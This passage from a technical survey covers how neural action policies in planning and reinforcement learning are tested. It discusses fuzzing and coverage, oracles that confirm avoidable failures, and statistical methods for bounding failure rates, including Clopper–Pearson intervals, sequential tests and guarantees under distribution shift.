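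The comparison of CureFuzz with and without curiosity is more relevant, and it shows large gains. However, the original evaluation of MDPFuzz also reported a clear benefit from its novelty score, and that benefit disappeared when other researchers tested it. On ACAS Xu, CureFuzz without curiosity found a quarter as many crashes as MDPFuzz, whereas the replication's unguided fuzzer found almost three times as many as MDPFuzz. The two unguided fuzzers choose start states differently, so these results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that such comparisons depend heavily on the implementation.

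Kang and colleagues' benchmark includes the missing baseline, random testing. CureFuzz found fewer crashes than random testing but slightly more types of crash in CARLA. Curiosity may therefore add some variety, but the evidence that it finds more failures is poor.

The evidence for quality-diversity search is stronger, because its evaluation included random testing and gave every method the same number of tests. MAP-Elites is the safer choice of the two, but the evidence for its advantage in variety comes mostly from one use case. QDFuzz did worse than random testing at finding different types of crash in CARLA.

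Evaluating any of these methods requires counting failures carefully. *DreamTest* (2026), which predicts failures with a learned model of the environment, warns that a search can score well by replaying the failures it started with. Its evaluation reruns every test on the final policy and counts only new failures.

### Full coverage and a missed failure

Coverage is most useful for finding what the tests have missed. If no test has combined a low battery with a wet floor, the tester can construct one or find out why that state is impossible. Coverage also shows when a search keeps returning to the same few cells of the grid. The tester should choose the variables and the grid before seeing the results, and keep them fixed when comparing methods.

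A method with lower coverage can still find more failures. In Coop Navi, when coverage was measured with five bins, G-Model covered about a third as many cells as CureFuzz but found more than twice as many crashes, because it concentrated on agents near the edges of the permitted area.

Full coverage doesn't rule out a serious failure either. The four states in the robot's pool together contain every possible pair of facts, so pairwise coverage is 100%. Suppose the policy reaches the goal from all four but gets stuck when the battery is low, the floor is wet and the load is heavy. Every pair of facts in that state is already in the pool, so the state has novelty 3 and the filter rejects it, leaving the tester with full coverage and no failures.

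The failure rate depends on how often the robot starts in that state. If it starts there on 1% of its trips and always succeeds from the other states, the failure rate is 1%. If it works in a wet warehouse and starts there on 60% of its trips, the failure rate is 60%. Coverage is 100% in both cases. Setting D to 3 would allow the missing state into the pool, but a failure that depends on four variables could still be missed in the same way. Full coverage guarantees that no such state is missed only when D equals the number of variables, which means testing every state.

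## Confirming that a better decision existed

Testing produces a list of states from which the policy failed to reach the goal or reached it by a plan that may be suboptimal. The tester then has to find out which of these states are bugs, meaning that another policy would have done better. This requires checking whether any plan exists if the policy missed the goal, or whether a better plan exists if it reached the goal. Answering the second question exactly can be as hard as optimal planning. People often train a policy because planning is too slow for their problems, so a tester who could always answer both questions might not need the policy.

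Testers therefore use test oracles that give one-sided answers. In deterministic planning, a state is definitely a bug if a sound oracle confirms it as one. If the oracle does not, the policy may have done as well as possible, or the oracle may have missed a better plan.

### Why a lower bound on cost is not enough

Planning researchers have developed many fast ways to calculate a lower bound on the cost of the best plan, but an upper bound usually comes from an actual plan. Steinmetz and colleagues proved that lower bounds cannot help confirm bugs without the work of finding a better plan.

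Suppose the policy's plan costs 12, the lower bound is 7 and the tester knows of another plan that costs 10:

```
   lower bound          known plan    policy's plan
        7                   10             12
--------|-------------------|--------------|------> cost
        <---- best plan ---->
```

The best plan costs between 7 and 10, so the policy's plan costs at least 2 more than necessary and the state is a bug. Without the known plan, the best cost could be anything from 7 to 12. Raising the lower bound to 11 would not show whether the state is a bug, because the best plan might still cost 12. A lower bound of 12 would prove that the state is not a bug.

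Comparing two states does not get around this. Suppose the policy's plan costs 10 from state s₀ and 14 from a nearby state s, while the best plan costs at least 8 from s₀ and at most 11 from s. The best cost can then rise by at most 3 between the two states, but the policy's cost rises by 4, so s must be a bug. This argument is valid but unnecessary, since the upper bound of 11 is already below the policy's 14.

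The same thing happens in every such comparison. Let h be the lower bound and H the upper bound. The argument needs

V^π(s) − V^π(s₀) > H(s) − h(s₀).

The policy cannot do better than the lower bound, so V^π(s₀) is at least h(s₀). Therefore V^π(s) > H(s), which confirms the bug without using s₀. Steinmetz and colleagues showed that the opposite comparison, where s is easier than s₀ but the policy improves too little, reduces to the same condition.

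Lower bounds can identify dead ends, prove that a plan is optimal, and let a search discard branches that cannot beat the policy. But confirming a bug requires evidence that a better result than the policy's is achievable, which a lower bound does not provide.

### Searching for a better plan

The most direct oracles search for that better plan. Steinmetz and colleagues tried three approaches:

- **Plan improvement.** A program called Aras takes the policy's plan and looks for a cheaper one. It needs a complete plan to start from, so it cannot help when the policy misses the goal.
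- **Lookahead.** The oracle tries every sequence of up to two actions and runs the policy from each resulting state. It confirms a bug if the two parts together cost less than the policy's original plan, or if they reach a goal that the policy missed.
- **Undoing actions.** If every action has an inverse, the system can return to the state where the fuzzer's random walk began and follow the policy from there. For example, suppose the policy's plan costs 20 from the start of the walk and 26 from the end, and walking back costs 3. Going back first costs 23 in total, so the end state is a bug.

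Lookahead was limited to two actions because running the policy is slow. If each state has ten applicable actions, two steps lead to about 100 states. At 20 seconds per run, checking one test state takes over half an hour.

The table shows how often each oracle found a lower-cost plan in 2022, as a percentage of the test states from which the policy reached the goal.

| Domain | Undoing actions | Lookahead | Aras | Any of the three |
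|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 0.5% | 15.2% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| Transport | 1.5% | 37.1% | 48.6% | 48.8% |
| Blocksworld | 5.0% | 49.0% | 20.1% | 56.5% |
| Satellite | 1.0% | 70.5% | 37.4% | 74.9% |
| Scanalyzer | 0.1% | 12.3% | 7.9% | 16.3% |

A tester using only lookahead would have concluded that the Gripper policy was usually close to optimal, and using only Aras would have missed about half of the confirmed bugs in Satellite. Going back was rarely worthwhile.

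Undoing actions is far more useful when the policy misses the goal. If the system can undo the effects of every action, every state is solvable, so every missed goal is a bug and no search is necessary. These known bugs can also be used to check the lookahead oracle, which confirmed 97.8% of them in Transport, 65.3% in Blocksworld, 40.7% in Scanalyzer and 19.8% in VisitAll. Lookahead changes only the first two decisions and then relies on the policy, so it can easily miss an error that the policy makes much later.

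### Comparing a state with a harder one

Metamorphic testing comes from software engineering, where testers often do not know the correct output for an input but do know how the outputs for two inputs should be related. Eniser and colleagues applied the idea to policies in 2022. If a policy fails from one state but succeeds from a harder one, the failure was avoidable.

In their Highway game, suppose the policy crashes on a road with five other cars but gets through when there is a sixth. The driving decisions that avoided six cars would also have avoided the original five, so the tester can tell that the crash was a bug without knowing the best way to drive.

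The same argument works for probabilities of failure. If t is easier than s, then

lowest possible at t ≤ lowest possible at s ≤ policy's at s.

If the policy is more likely to fail from t than from s, its probability of failure from t is higher than the lowest possible, so t is a bug.

For each test state, the oracle generated up to 500 harder versions and checked whether the policy did better on any of them. It added a car in Highway, raised the ground in a lunar landing game and made the terrain rougher for a two-legged robot. Each version had only one small change, since a policy is unlikely to do better on a much harder problem.

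In Highway, where Eniser and colleagues could also calculate the exact answer, the oracle found an average of 553.2 of the 588.7 bugs among the test states and 71.2 of the 79.8 seed-bugs (failures avoidable under the same seed). In the lunar landing game, a separate search showed that at least half of the policy's failures were unavoidable, so treating every failure as a bug would have greatly overstated the number of bugs.

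The method depends on the "easier" state really being easier. That is clear when a car is removed from the road, but less clear for the walking robot, because joint movements that work on rough ground might make it fall on smooth ground. The oracle also can't confirm a bug in a state if the policy fails from every version of that state, so a very bad policy may have few confirmed bugs.

### Passing bounds from state to state

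*Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action Policy Testing* removed the need to design these comparisons by hand in classical planning. Its method calculates a dominance function D(s, t), which is a lower bound on the cost of the best plan from s minus the cost of the best plan from t. If D(s, t) is negative, the best plan from t may have a higher cost, but by at most |D(s, t)|. To calculate D, a program splits the problem's variables into groups, compares the two states' values in each group and adds up the results.

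If the best plan from s costs at most u(s), then the best plan from t costs at most

u(t) = u(s) − D(s, t).

Suppose the policy's plan from s costs 5, and t is at least 2 cheaper than s. The best plan from t then costs at most 5 − 2 = 3. If the policy's plan from t costs 4, t is a bug. The new bound can also confirm bugs elsewhere:

| State | What the tester knows | Upper bound on best cost | Policy's cost | Result |
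|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | The policy's plan costs 5 | 5 | 5 | Not confirmed |
| t | At least 2 cheaper than s | 5 − 2 = 3 | 4 | Bug |
| r | The policy moves from r to t at a cost of 1 | 3 + 1 = 4 | 5 | Bug |
| v | At most 1 more expensive than t | 3 + 1 = 4 | Never reaches the goal | Bug |

The oracle confirms the bug at v without constructing a plan from v. This is consistent with the negative result because the dominance function gives an upper bound that is better than the policy's result. If a search later finds a plan from t that costs 2, the bounds for r and v both fall to 3.

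The 2023 experiments compared two ways of using dominance functions. A state-morphing oracle ran the policy on up to ten versions of the test state, each with one variable changed. A bound-maintenance oracle stored the bounds from all earlier runs and passed them between states, as in the example. The combined oracle added search to bound maintenance. For the "planning search" column, the experiments used Aras if the policy had reached the goal and a simple planner if it had not. The results are percentages of test states confirmed as bugs.

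| Domain | State morphing | Bound maintenance, no search | Planning search | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 11.0% | 32.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Satellite | 42.7% | 52.7% | 54.5% | 58.1% |
| Storage | 10.8% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Transport | 25.0% | 27.5% | 35.3% | 35.4% |

In Gripper, Storage and Transport, comparing states added almost nothing to what search eventually found. But in five of the nine domains, including Satellite, the combined oracle confirmed more bugs than either of its parts. In Transport and two other domains, bound maintenance with a limited search was ahead for more than half an hour before a pure search oracle overtook it, so it is a good choice for a developer who wants some bugs quickly. The speeds partly reflect the slow ASNets in the experiment, and a faster policy would help state morphing most.

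### Using policies saved during training

Training usually produces many intermediate versions of a policy. In 2026, Sievers and colleagues used these versions as a source of better plans. They had 240 saved ASNets policies, chose one to test and kept 20 others for comparison. The simple version of their oracle works as follows:

1. Run the policy under test from the test state and record the cost.
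2. Choose the saved policy that has found bugs in the largest share of its attempts so far. Policies that have not yet run start with a perfect score, so that each is likely to get a turn.
3. Run it, but stop as soon as its cost reaches that of the policy under test.
4. Report a bug if the saved policy reaches the goal at a lower cost. Otherwise, try another one, up to a total of five.

An extended version also combines parts of different runs. Suppose the tested policy reaches an intermediate state at a cost of 4, then the goal at a further cost of 6. A saved policy reaches the same state at a cost of 2 but then loops without reaching the goal. Joining the first part of the saved policy's run to the second part of the tested policy's run gives a plan with a cost of 8 instead of 10. A saved policy can therefore reveal a bug even if it does worse than the tested policy overall.

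The extended oracle also starts saved policies from some states along the tested policy's run. If one of those states is a bug, so is every earlier state on the run.

The next table compares this oracle with the strongest earlier one, which combines bound maintenance and search. The first three result columns give the percentage of missed goals confirmed as bugs, and the last three give the percentage of successful runs shown to be suboptimal.

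| Domain | Missed goals: earlier oracle | Missed goals: saved policies | Missed goals: both | Suboptimal: earlier oracle | Suboptimal: saved policies | Suboptimal: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 48.1% | 35.4% | 75.0% | 33.4% | 68.5% | 77.4% |
| Transport | 98.6% | 95.7% | 99.3% | 36.9% | 47.1% | 56.3% |
| Satellite | 96.9% | 100% | 100% | 47.0% | 36.1% | 50.9% |
| Childsnack | 2.7% | 2.8% | 3.2% | 42.4% | 25.7% | 42.8% |
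| Sokoban | 73.2% | 6.1% | 73.2% | 28.5% | 5.3% | 28.5% |

The two oracles found largely different missed-goal bugs in Blocksworld. In Sokoban, the saved policies added nothing, probably because they had similar weaknesses. The tested policy solved 7 of the 43 Sokoban problems, and running ten policies in turn solved only 8. A tester can check beforehand how many problems the saved policies solve together. If they solve hardly any more than the tested policy, a separate planner is likely to be a better use of the time.

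### AIProbe's separate planner

AIProbe, the tool presented in *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing*, uses a planner that is independent of the policy and its training. The planner estimates how many actions the task needs, samples action sequences of that length and tries them in the simulator. It continues from the states they reach and backtracks from unsafe ones. If it finds no plan, a breadth-first search, which tries all shorter sequences before longer ones, is supposed to check that the task is impossible.

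In the three-agent task Coop Navi, AIProbe generated 10,000 tasks per experiment. On average, it attributed 98.2 failures to the agents and classed 47.8 tasks as unsolvable. When the agents could not observe each other's positions, the average number of failures attributed to them rose to 4,687.6. This shows that the method can expose a serious defect in what the agents observe.

The "unsolvable" label is less reliable. In a separate comparison, each search had 30 minutes per task:

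| Domain | Search | Plan found | Declared unsolvable | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | Breadth-first | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| Lava | AIProbe | 3,062 | 6,938 | 0 |
| Coop Navi | Breadth-first | 9,872 | 0 | 128 |
| Coop Navi | AIProbe | 9,939 | 34 | 27 |
| Flappy Bird | Breadth-first | 1,411 | 20 | 8,569 |
| Flappy Bird | AIProbe | 1,472 | 817 | 7,711 |

AIProbe and breadth-first search agree in Lava, where the world is a grid and an exhaustive search is practical. In Coop Navi, breadth-first search confirmed none of AIProbe's 34 verdicts that a task is unsolvable. Most of the 817 such verdicts in Flappy Bird are also unconfirmed. AIProbe samples action sequences, so it may have missed the ones that work. Finding a plan is therefore much stronger evidence that a task is solvable than failing to find one is that it is unsolvable.

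About 7,880 of the 10,000 BipedalWalker tasks ended in failure, but AIProbe also could not determine what was responsible for these failures. Its planner only works in deterministic environments, and in BipedalWalker the same actions did not always have exactly the same effects.

### When both values are estimates

When outcomes are random, the tester usually has to estimate each policy's value from sample runs, and one policy may look better only because its runs happened to go well. Chance can also distort a comparison of one policy's results from an easier state and a harder one.

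In the earlier truck example, braking at once from (6, 3) fails in 3.7% of runs, and holding the speed once before braking fails in 27.1%. Even with a difference this large, a tester who runs each policy five times has a 17% chance of seeing no failures. With so few runs, Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two failure rates from small samples, would confirm the difference only about 2% of the time.

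The table gives the approximate number of runs each policy needs for a 90% chance of confirming a real difference with this test. The first column of results allows a 5% chance of a false alarm for one state, and the second allows a 5% chance of at least one false alarm across 1,000 states.

| Failure rates | Runs per policy, one state | Runs per policy at each of 1,000 states |
|---|---|---|
| 27.1% and 3.7% | 50 | 130 |
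| 10% and 8% | 3,600 | 11,000 |

The stricter limit matters because a 5% risk per state would produce about 50 false alarms among 1,000 states with no bugs. Trying many alternatives for the same state also raises the risk of a false alarm. In 2022, Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure probability from 50 runs and compared it with up to 500 others, without a statistical test. If the policy's true failure rate were 10% at a test state and at all 500 harder versions, at least one harder version would appear to have a lower rate about 99% of the time. The risk is smaller if the harder versions do cause more failures, but the tester cannot assume that they do.

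Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, used a stricter rule. They ran the policy N times each from an easier and a harder state, paired up the runs, and reported a bug only if the easier state gave a lower reward in every pair. If the two states had the same distribution of rewards and there were no ties, the chance of a false alarm would be 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 0.1% with ten pairs. However, the rule misses many bugs. If the easier state had an 80% chance of doing worse in each pair, it would do worse in all ten only 11% of the time, and adding more pairs would lower that chance further. A sign test, which checks whether the number of worse results is higher than chance would explain, allows some disagreement between pairs and becomes more sensitive with extra runs.

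Comparing policies by numerical reward can take fewer runs than comparing them by pass or fail. *Learning from the Test* (2026) runs the tested policy and a "challenger" policy five times each by default, and reports a bug only if the challenger's rewards are significantly higher. If both policies had the same distribution of rewards, all five of the challenger's results would be higher than all five of the tested policy's about once in 252 comparisons. On a simulated hopping robot in random wind, the method detected 171% more bugs than the best competing method. Five runs can still miss small differences and rare failures.

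A practical approach is to use a few runs per state to find promising candidates, and then test only those with new runs. Reusing the first runs would favour alternatives that did well by chance. If the simulator allows it, running both policies with the same seeds can remove some of the noise, but the test must then compare the two policies' results seed by seed.

Testers using an ordinary significance test should choose the number of runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the difference looks significant raises the chance of a false alarm. If each run is expensive, as with a physical robot, a sequential test lets them check the results along the way without raising that chance. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) develops one for comparing two policies when only 10 or 50 trials may be feasible.

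If the tester already knows the value that a good policy can achieve, they only need to estimate the tested policy's value. *Policy Testing in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies how to decide whether a policy's value is above or below a threshold with as few samples as possible, while keeping the probability of a wrong answer below a chosen limit. It assumes the value is not exactly at the threshold, because sampling could not reliably settle that case.

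### States that no oracle confirms

An unconfirmed failure may be a bug, or it may have been unavoidable. In Scanalyzer, lookahead left about 59% of the missed goals in the 2022 tests unconfirmed, and all of them were bugs. In Floortile, it confirmed only 0.7% of the missed goals, but an exact check written for that domain showed that only 4.6% were avoidable.

Most domains have no such check. In Sievers and colleagues' Childsnack tests, the policy failed to reach the goal from 2,493 states, and the strongest oracle confirmed about 80 of them as bugs. The tester can rule out some of the rest by proving that they are dead ends. If the policy reaches the goal but its plan may be suboptimal, a lower bound on the optimal cost that equals the policy's cost rules out a bug. The tester should report all other unconfirmed cases as undecided.

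In deterministic planning, the number of confirmed bugs is a minimum for the states tested. With random outcomes, some confirmed bugs may be false alarms, so the true number could be lower. Finding no bugs does not show that the policy has none, and a different oracle can change the count for the same policy and test states. In Sokoban, a tester using only saved policies would have confirmed 6.1% of the missed goals as bugs, while bound maintenance with search confirmed 73.2%.

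## Estimating a failure rate from sampled runs

A list of confirmed bugs shows where a policy goes wrong, but an operator also needs to know how often it will fail in use. The failure rate is the probability that a run ends in failure when start states and action outcomes follow a stated distribution. Testers estimate it by drawing runs from that distribution and counting the failures, including those that no policy could have avoided.

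### What the tester has to fix in advance

A failure rate has no meaning until the tester has fixed five things. The truck with unreliable brakes illustrates the first two.

- The distribution of start states. If every run starts at (6, 3), a truck that brakes at every step fails in 3.7% of runs. If half the runs start at (3, 3) instead, the rate is 15.4%.
- The outcome probabilities. If each braking attempt fails with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the rate from (6, 3) rises from 3.7% to 13.6%.
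- The length of a run. A policy with a one in 1,000 chance of failing at each step fails in 9.5% of 100-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs.
- The failure condition.
- The policy version, including the rule that turns its scores into an action.

The failure condition can decide whether a policy passes. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested policies for simulated robots and counted a run as a failure if the robot failed its task or exceeded a limit on unsafe behaviour. In one driving task, a policy failed the task in 1.6% of 10,000 runs (upper confidence bound 2.0%), exceeded the safety limit in 3.0% (3.4%) and did at least one of these in 4.6% (5.1%). With a maximum acceptable rate of 5%, the policy would have passed a test of either condition alone, but it failed the combined test.

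The size of the budget mattered even more. In a navigation task with small disturbances, raising the budget from 25 to 100 lowered the average upper limit for one policy from 47.5% to 3.3%. A tester who chose the budget after seeing the results could therefore have reported very different limits for the same policy.

### When every run is clean

Suppose a policy passes n independent runs. If its failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

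(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the failure rate were above the limit, all n runs would succeed less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

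The 95% means that if many testers used the method on many policies, at most 5% of the upper limits they calculated would be below the true failure rate of the policy tested.

A thousand runs without a failure are not enough to support a claim that a policy fails less than once in 1,000 runs. A policy with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing them all (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Very low failure rates are impractical to check this way. At one second per run, three million runs take about 35 days, and even one failure near the end would mean the record was no longer failure-free.

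### When some runs fail

If 5 of 1,000 runs fail, the best single estimate is 0.5%, but the true rate could easily be twice that. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives exact limits. Its lower limit is the rate at which five or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and its upper limit is the rate at which five or fewer would. With B(q; a, b) for the q-quantile of the beta distribution, the 95% interval for k failures in n runs is

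[B(0.025; k, n − k + 1), B(0.975; k + 1, n − k)].

For 5 failures in 1,000 runs, this gives 0.16% to 1.16%.

Most textbooks give an interval based on the normal distribution, which runs from 0.06% to 0.94% for the same data. If no run fails, this interval shrinks to exactly 0%, even after only ten runs. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) advises against using it because it misses the true value more often than it should.

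Hoeffding's inequality is valid but wasteful. It guarantees that an estimate is within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ, if

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445 runs to estimate a failure rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. Budde and colleagues calculate that Clopper–Pearson needs at most 9,701. The difference is far larger for low failure rates. To show that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester using Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million runs even if none of them fails, compared with 2,995 using the zero-failure formula.

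Hoeffding's inequality is more useful for average reward or cost, since Clopper–Pearson only covers pass-or-fail results. However, its margin is proportional to the range of possible values. One of GS and colleagues' policies had an average reward of 21.7 over 10,000 runs, but the inequality guaranteed only that the true average was above −278. For a fixed number of runs, Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, because it uses the whole distribution of results and never gives a wider interval than Hoeffding's.

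### Stopping early

Many testers would rather start with a few runs and add more if the result is unclear. GS and colleagues list how many runs a tester needs to show, with 90% confidence, that a failure rate is at most 5%. The tester needs 45 runs if none fail, 77 if one fails, 105 if two fail and 132 if three fail. They suggest adding runs only while the results so far leave a chance of showing that the rate is this low.

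An ordinary Clopper–Pearson interval is not valid when the tester checks the results repeatedly and stops at the first pass. Suppose a policy fails in exactly 5% of runs, and the tester checks after 45, 77, 105 and 132 runs. The policy has about a 10% chance of passing the first check, as intended, but about a 20% chance of passing at least one of the four. The chance rises because a lucky streak can end the test at any check, while an unlucky streak only leads to more runs.

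The error keeps growing with the number of checks. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that, with common types of interval, a tester who can keep sampling indefinitely will eventually get an interval that excludes the true value. The mistake is widespread. Budde and colleagues found ten statistical tools that could choose the number of runs for estimating a probability, and only two of them used a method with a proven guarantee by default.

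If the tester only has to decide between a low rate and a high one, the sequential probability ratio test permits a check after every run. Take 0.1% as acceptable and 1% as unacceptable, with about a 5% chance of error either way. The score starts at zero and changes as follows:

- A failure adds ln(0.01/0.001), or 2.30, because failures are ten times as likely at the higher rate.
- A clean run subtracts ln(0.999/0.99), or 0.00905.
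- The policy passes if the score falls to −2.94 and is rejected if it reaches 2.94. (These limits are the logarithms of 1/19 and 19.)

A policy with no failures passes after 326 runs, and a policy with one failure passes after 581. The test rejects a policy that fails twice in the first 185 runs. A test with a fixed number of runs and the same error limits needs about 630. If the true failure rate is between 0.1% and 1%, the policy may pass or be rejected, which the tester should consider when choosing those two rates.

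A tester who wants a valid interval at every stage can use a confidence sequence, which gives an interval after each run, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. A cruder option is to plan ten checks and use a 99.5% interval at each, so the total risk of error is at most 5%. Kueffner and colleagues' methods needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best tool. However, those methods find the best achievable value in a model with unknown probabilities, which is harder than estimating the failure rate of a fixed policy, so a tester with a fixed policy should not expect the same saving.

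### Deep statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies these methods to runs simulated from a formal model. A Markov decision process leaves the choice of actions open, so the tester needs some way to make those choices. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, used the neural policy itself. The same five researchers reported larger experiments in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022). A run works as follows:

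1. The model passes its current state to the network.
2. The network returns an action.
3. The model draws one of the action's outcomes according to their probabilities.
4. These steps repeat until the run reaches the goal, fails or hits the step limit.

When the network chooses every action, only the outcomes are random, so the process is a Markov chain (a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities). The tester simulates runs of this chain until the estimated failure rate is precise enough. The method uses only the network's outputs and does not have to store the full set of states. If the network picks an inapplicable action, the run moves to a special "stalled" state, so the tester can measure how often this happens instead of silently replacing the action.

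Gros and colleagues tested networks on Racetrack, in which a vehicle must reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the network chooses one of nine accelerations, which has a 20% chance of having no effect. They estimated the probability of crashing from a stationary start in each cell of the track, aiming for an error of at most one percentage point with 95% confidence. They then coloured a map of the track according to these estimates.

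On the smallest track, the crash probability was mostly below 10%. On the other two, it was above 50% from large areas. The maps also revealed problems that the training results had hidden:

- A further 20,000 training episodes slightly raised the average reward and the overall chance of reaching the goal. In one area near the start, however, that chance fell below 25%.
- A policy trained only from the start line of a ring-shaped track had learned the lower route and ignored the upper one. Training from random positions fixed this.
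- When the chance of an acceleration having no effect rose to 50%, the policy matched the best possible one only near the goal. Gros and colleagues calculated the best possible results exactly from the model, so they could tell how much of the decline was avoidable.

The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately, so on a map with hundreds of cells, it is worth retesting a single bad cell with new runs before retraining the policy.

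The number of runs needed per cell barely changed as the tracks grew, even when the model had almost 150 million states. It depended mostly on the policy. Policies that nearly always crashed or nearly always succeeded needed few runs, and those in between needed the most. But longer tracks meant longer runs and more start cells, and the scaling experiments took 158,377 hours of processing time.

Later work has used the method during training as well as afterwards. Gros and colleagues describe MoGym, a toolbox that combines training and checking, and a project that used the estimates to improve reinforcement learning. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) recommends statistical model checking for networks trained to copy an expert. In its example, a network agrees with the expert in every state of a frozen lake except one, where it steps into a hole. The network's accuracy is almost perfect,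 but it may fall into the hole in a large share of runs.

If the real road is more slippery than the simulated one, more simulation will only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number.

### Why a hit rate is not a failure rate

Fuzzers search for failures, so the fraction of their tests that fail tends to overstate how often a policy fails in use. Even random tests give the failure rate in use only if their start states follow the distribution that the system will meet. Importance sampling can correct for a biased generator, but only if the tester knows how likely the generator was to produce each test.

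A hit rate can also be too low. If it counts only confirmed bugs, it leaves out unavoidable failures, such as those of the truck that brakes at every step.

### Repeated runs from the same start

Suppose 5% of start states always lead to failure and the rest never do. A tester picks ten start states at random and runs the policy 100 times from each. There is a 60% chance that none of the ten leads to failure, in which case all 1,000 runs succeed. Using n = 1,000 in the zero-failure formula then gives an upper limit of 0.3%, far below the true rate of 5%. The tester has only ten independent observations, and using n = 10 gives a limit of 26%.

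Drawing a new start state for every run is therefore the best way to estimate the overall failure rate. GS and colleagues also draw new random disturbances each time and fully reset the simulator, so that nothing carries over between runs.

Repeated runs help a tester learn about a particular start state, but it takes many of them. If the policy fails from that state 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 runs will show no failure. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate from one state is below 1%, a tester needs 299 runs without a failure. To make the same claim about 500 states at once, the tester can divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, and then needs 917 runs without a failure from each state, or about 460,000 in total.

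In *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) deal with both kinds of uncertainty together. They sample a set of tasks, which may differ in their start states or dynamics, and run a fixed policy many times on each. From these runs they calculate a lower limit on the policy's success rate in each task. They count the tasks whose limit clears a chosen threshold and use that count to derive a guarantee about new tasks from the same distribution. The calculation allows for the possibility that some of the limits are wrong.

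In one experiment, Schnitzer and colleagues used 200 tasks with 1,000 runs each. With their settings, if every task clears the threshold, the formula guarantees with 99% confidence that about 93% of new tasks will too. The number of tasks is the main constraint on this figure, and extra runs on the same 200 would hardly help. When they compared their guarantees with results from ten million runs per environment, none of the guarantees was too optimistic.

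### Averages that hide bad start states

A failure rate of 1% could mean that the policy fails in about one run in 100 from every start state, or that it always fails from 1% of start states. In the first case, the failures may be acceptable if the system can try again. In the second, a warehouse robot working in a corner where the policy always fails will never finish a job, however often it tries.

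The tester should therefore report results by group as well as overall. The groups could be regions of a map, as in Gros and colleagues' experiments, or conditions such as a low battery. The tester should choose them before the test, because a search through enough possible groups will find one with a high failure rate by chance. Another option is Schnitzer and colleagues' guarantee, which concerns the share of tasks that reach an acceptable success rate rather than the average success rate across tasks.

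### Reusing runs after training or selection

Runs that influenced the choice of a policy give a biased estimate of its failure rate. Suppose training produces 20 versions, each of which fails in 3% of runs, and the tester gives each version 100 runs. Any one version has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 shows none is 62%. If the tester picks that version and applies the zero-failure formula to the same 100 runs, the upper limit is 2.95%, which is below the true rate. Testing the chosen version on 100 new runs would restore the intended 5% risk of getting a limit below the true rate.

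Training on the test cases causes a similar problem, because the policy may learn those cases without improving elsewhere. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) describes a sound procedure that holds the policy fixed and draws start states independently of training and model selection before calculating any limits.

### Guarantees when conditions change

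Much recent work on statistical guarantees still relies on the older formulas. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) presents a guarantee based on conformal prediction, a general method that uses past errors to set limits on future ones. After k failures in n runs, it describes the probability of a safe run with a Beta(n − k, k + 1) distribution. The resulting lower limit on safety is equivalent to the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit on failure. Both limits require start states to come from the distribution the system will meet in use.

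A tester can relax this requirement by limiting how much the distribution may change. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event under the two. A failure is an event, so if the distance is at most ρ, the failure rate can rise by at most ρ. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a guarantee of this kind for deciding when to stop an optimization program, and the same reasoning works for policies. If 300 runs without a failure give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate and ρ is 2%, the new limit is 3%. More runs from the old distribution cannot bring it below 2%.

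This bound assumes that every change in the distribution falls on states from which the policy fails, as happened when the delivery robot in the earlier example moved to a wet warehouse. But the bound is the same for a policy that works well on wet floors.

*Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control* (2026) instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which also measures how far the values have moved. Its penalty depends on how sensitive each controller is to the change, so the guarantee weakens less for a robust controller. In both approaches, someone has to supply the size of the change, and it cannot be estimated from runs under the old conditions.

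A more direct option is to measure the failure rate under several possible conditions. GS and colleagues did this with random noise. In their navigation task, the best policy failed in 2.9% of runs without noise and 3.0% with the highest level of noise in its actions. With Gaussian noise in its observations, the rate rose to 38.9% at the lower level tested and 67.4% at the higher one. An "adversarial" disturbance of its observations hardly changed the rate, which suggests that the attack was weak. Passing a test with one type of noise is therefore poor evidence of how a policy will perform under another.

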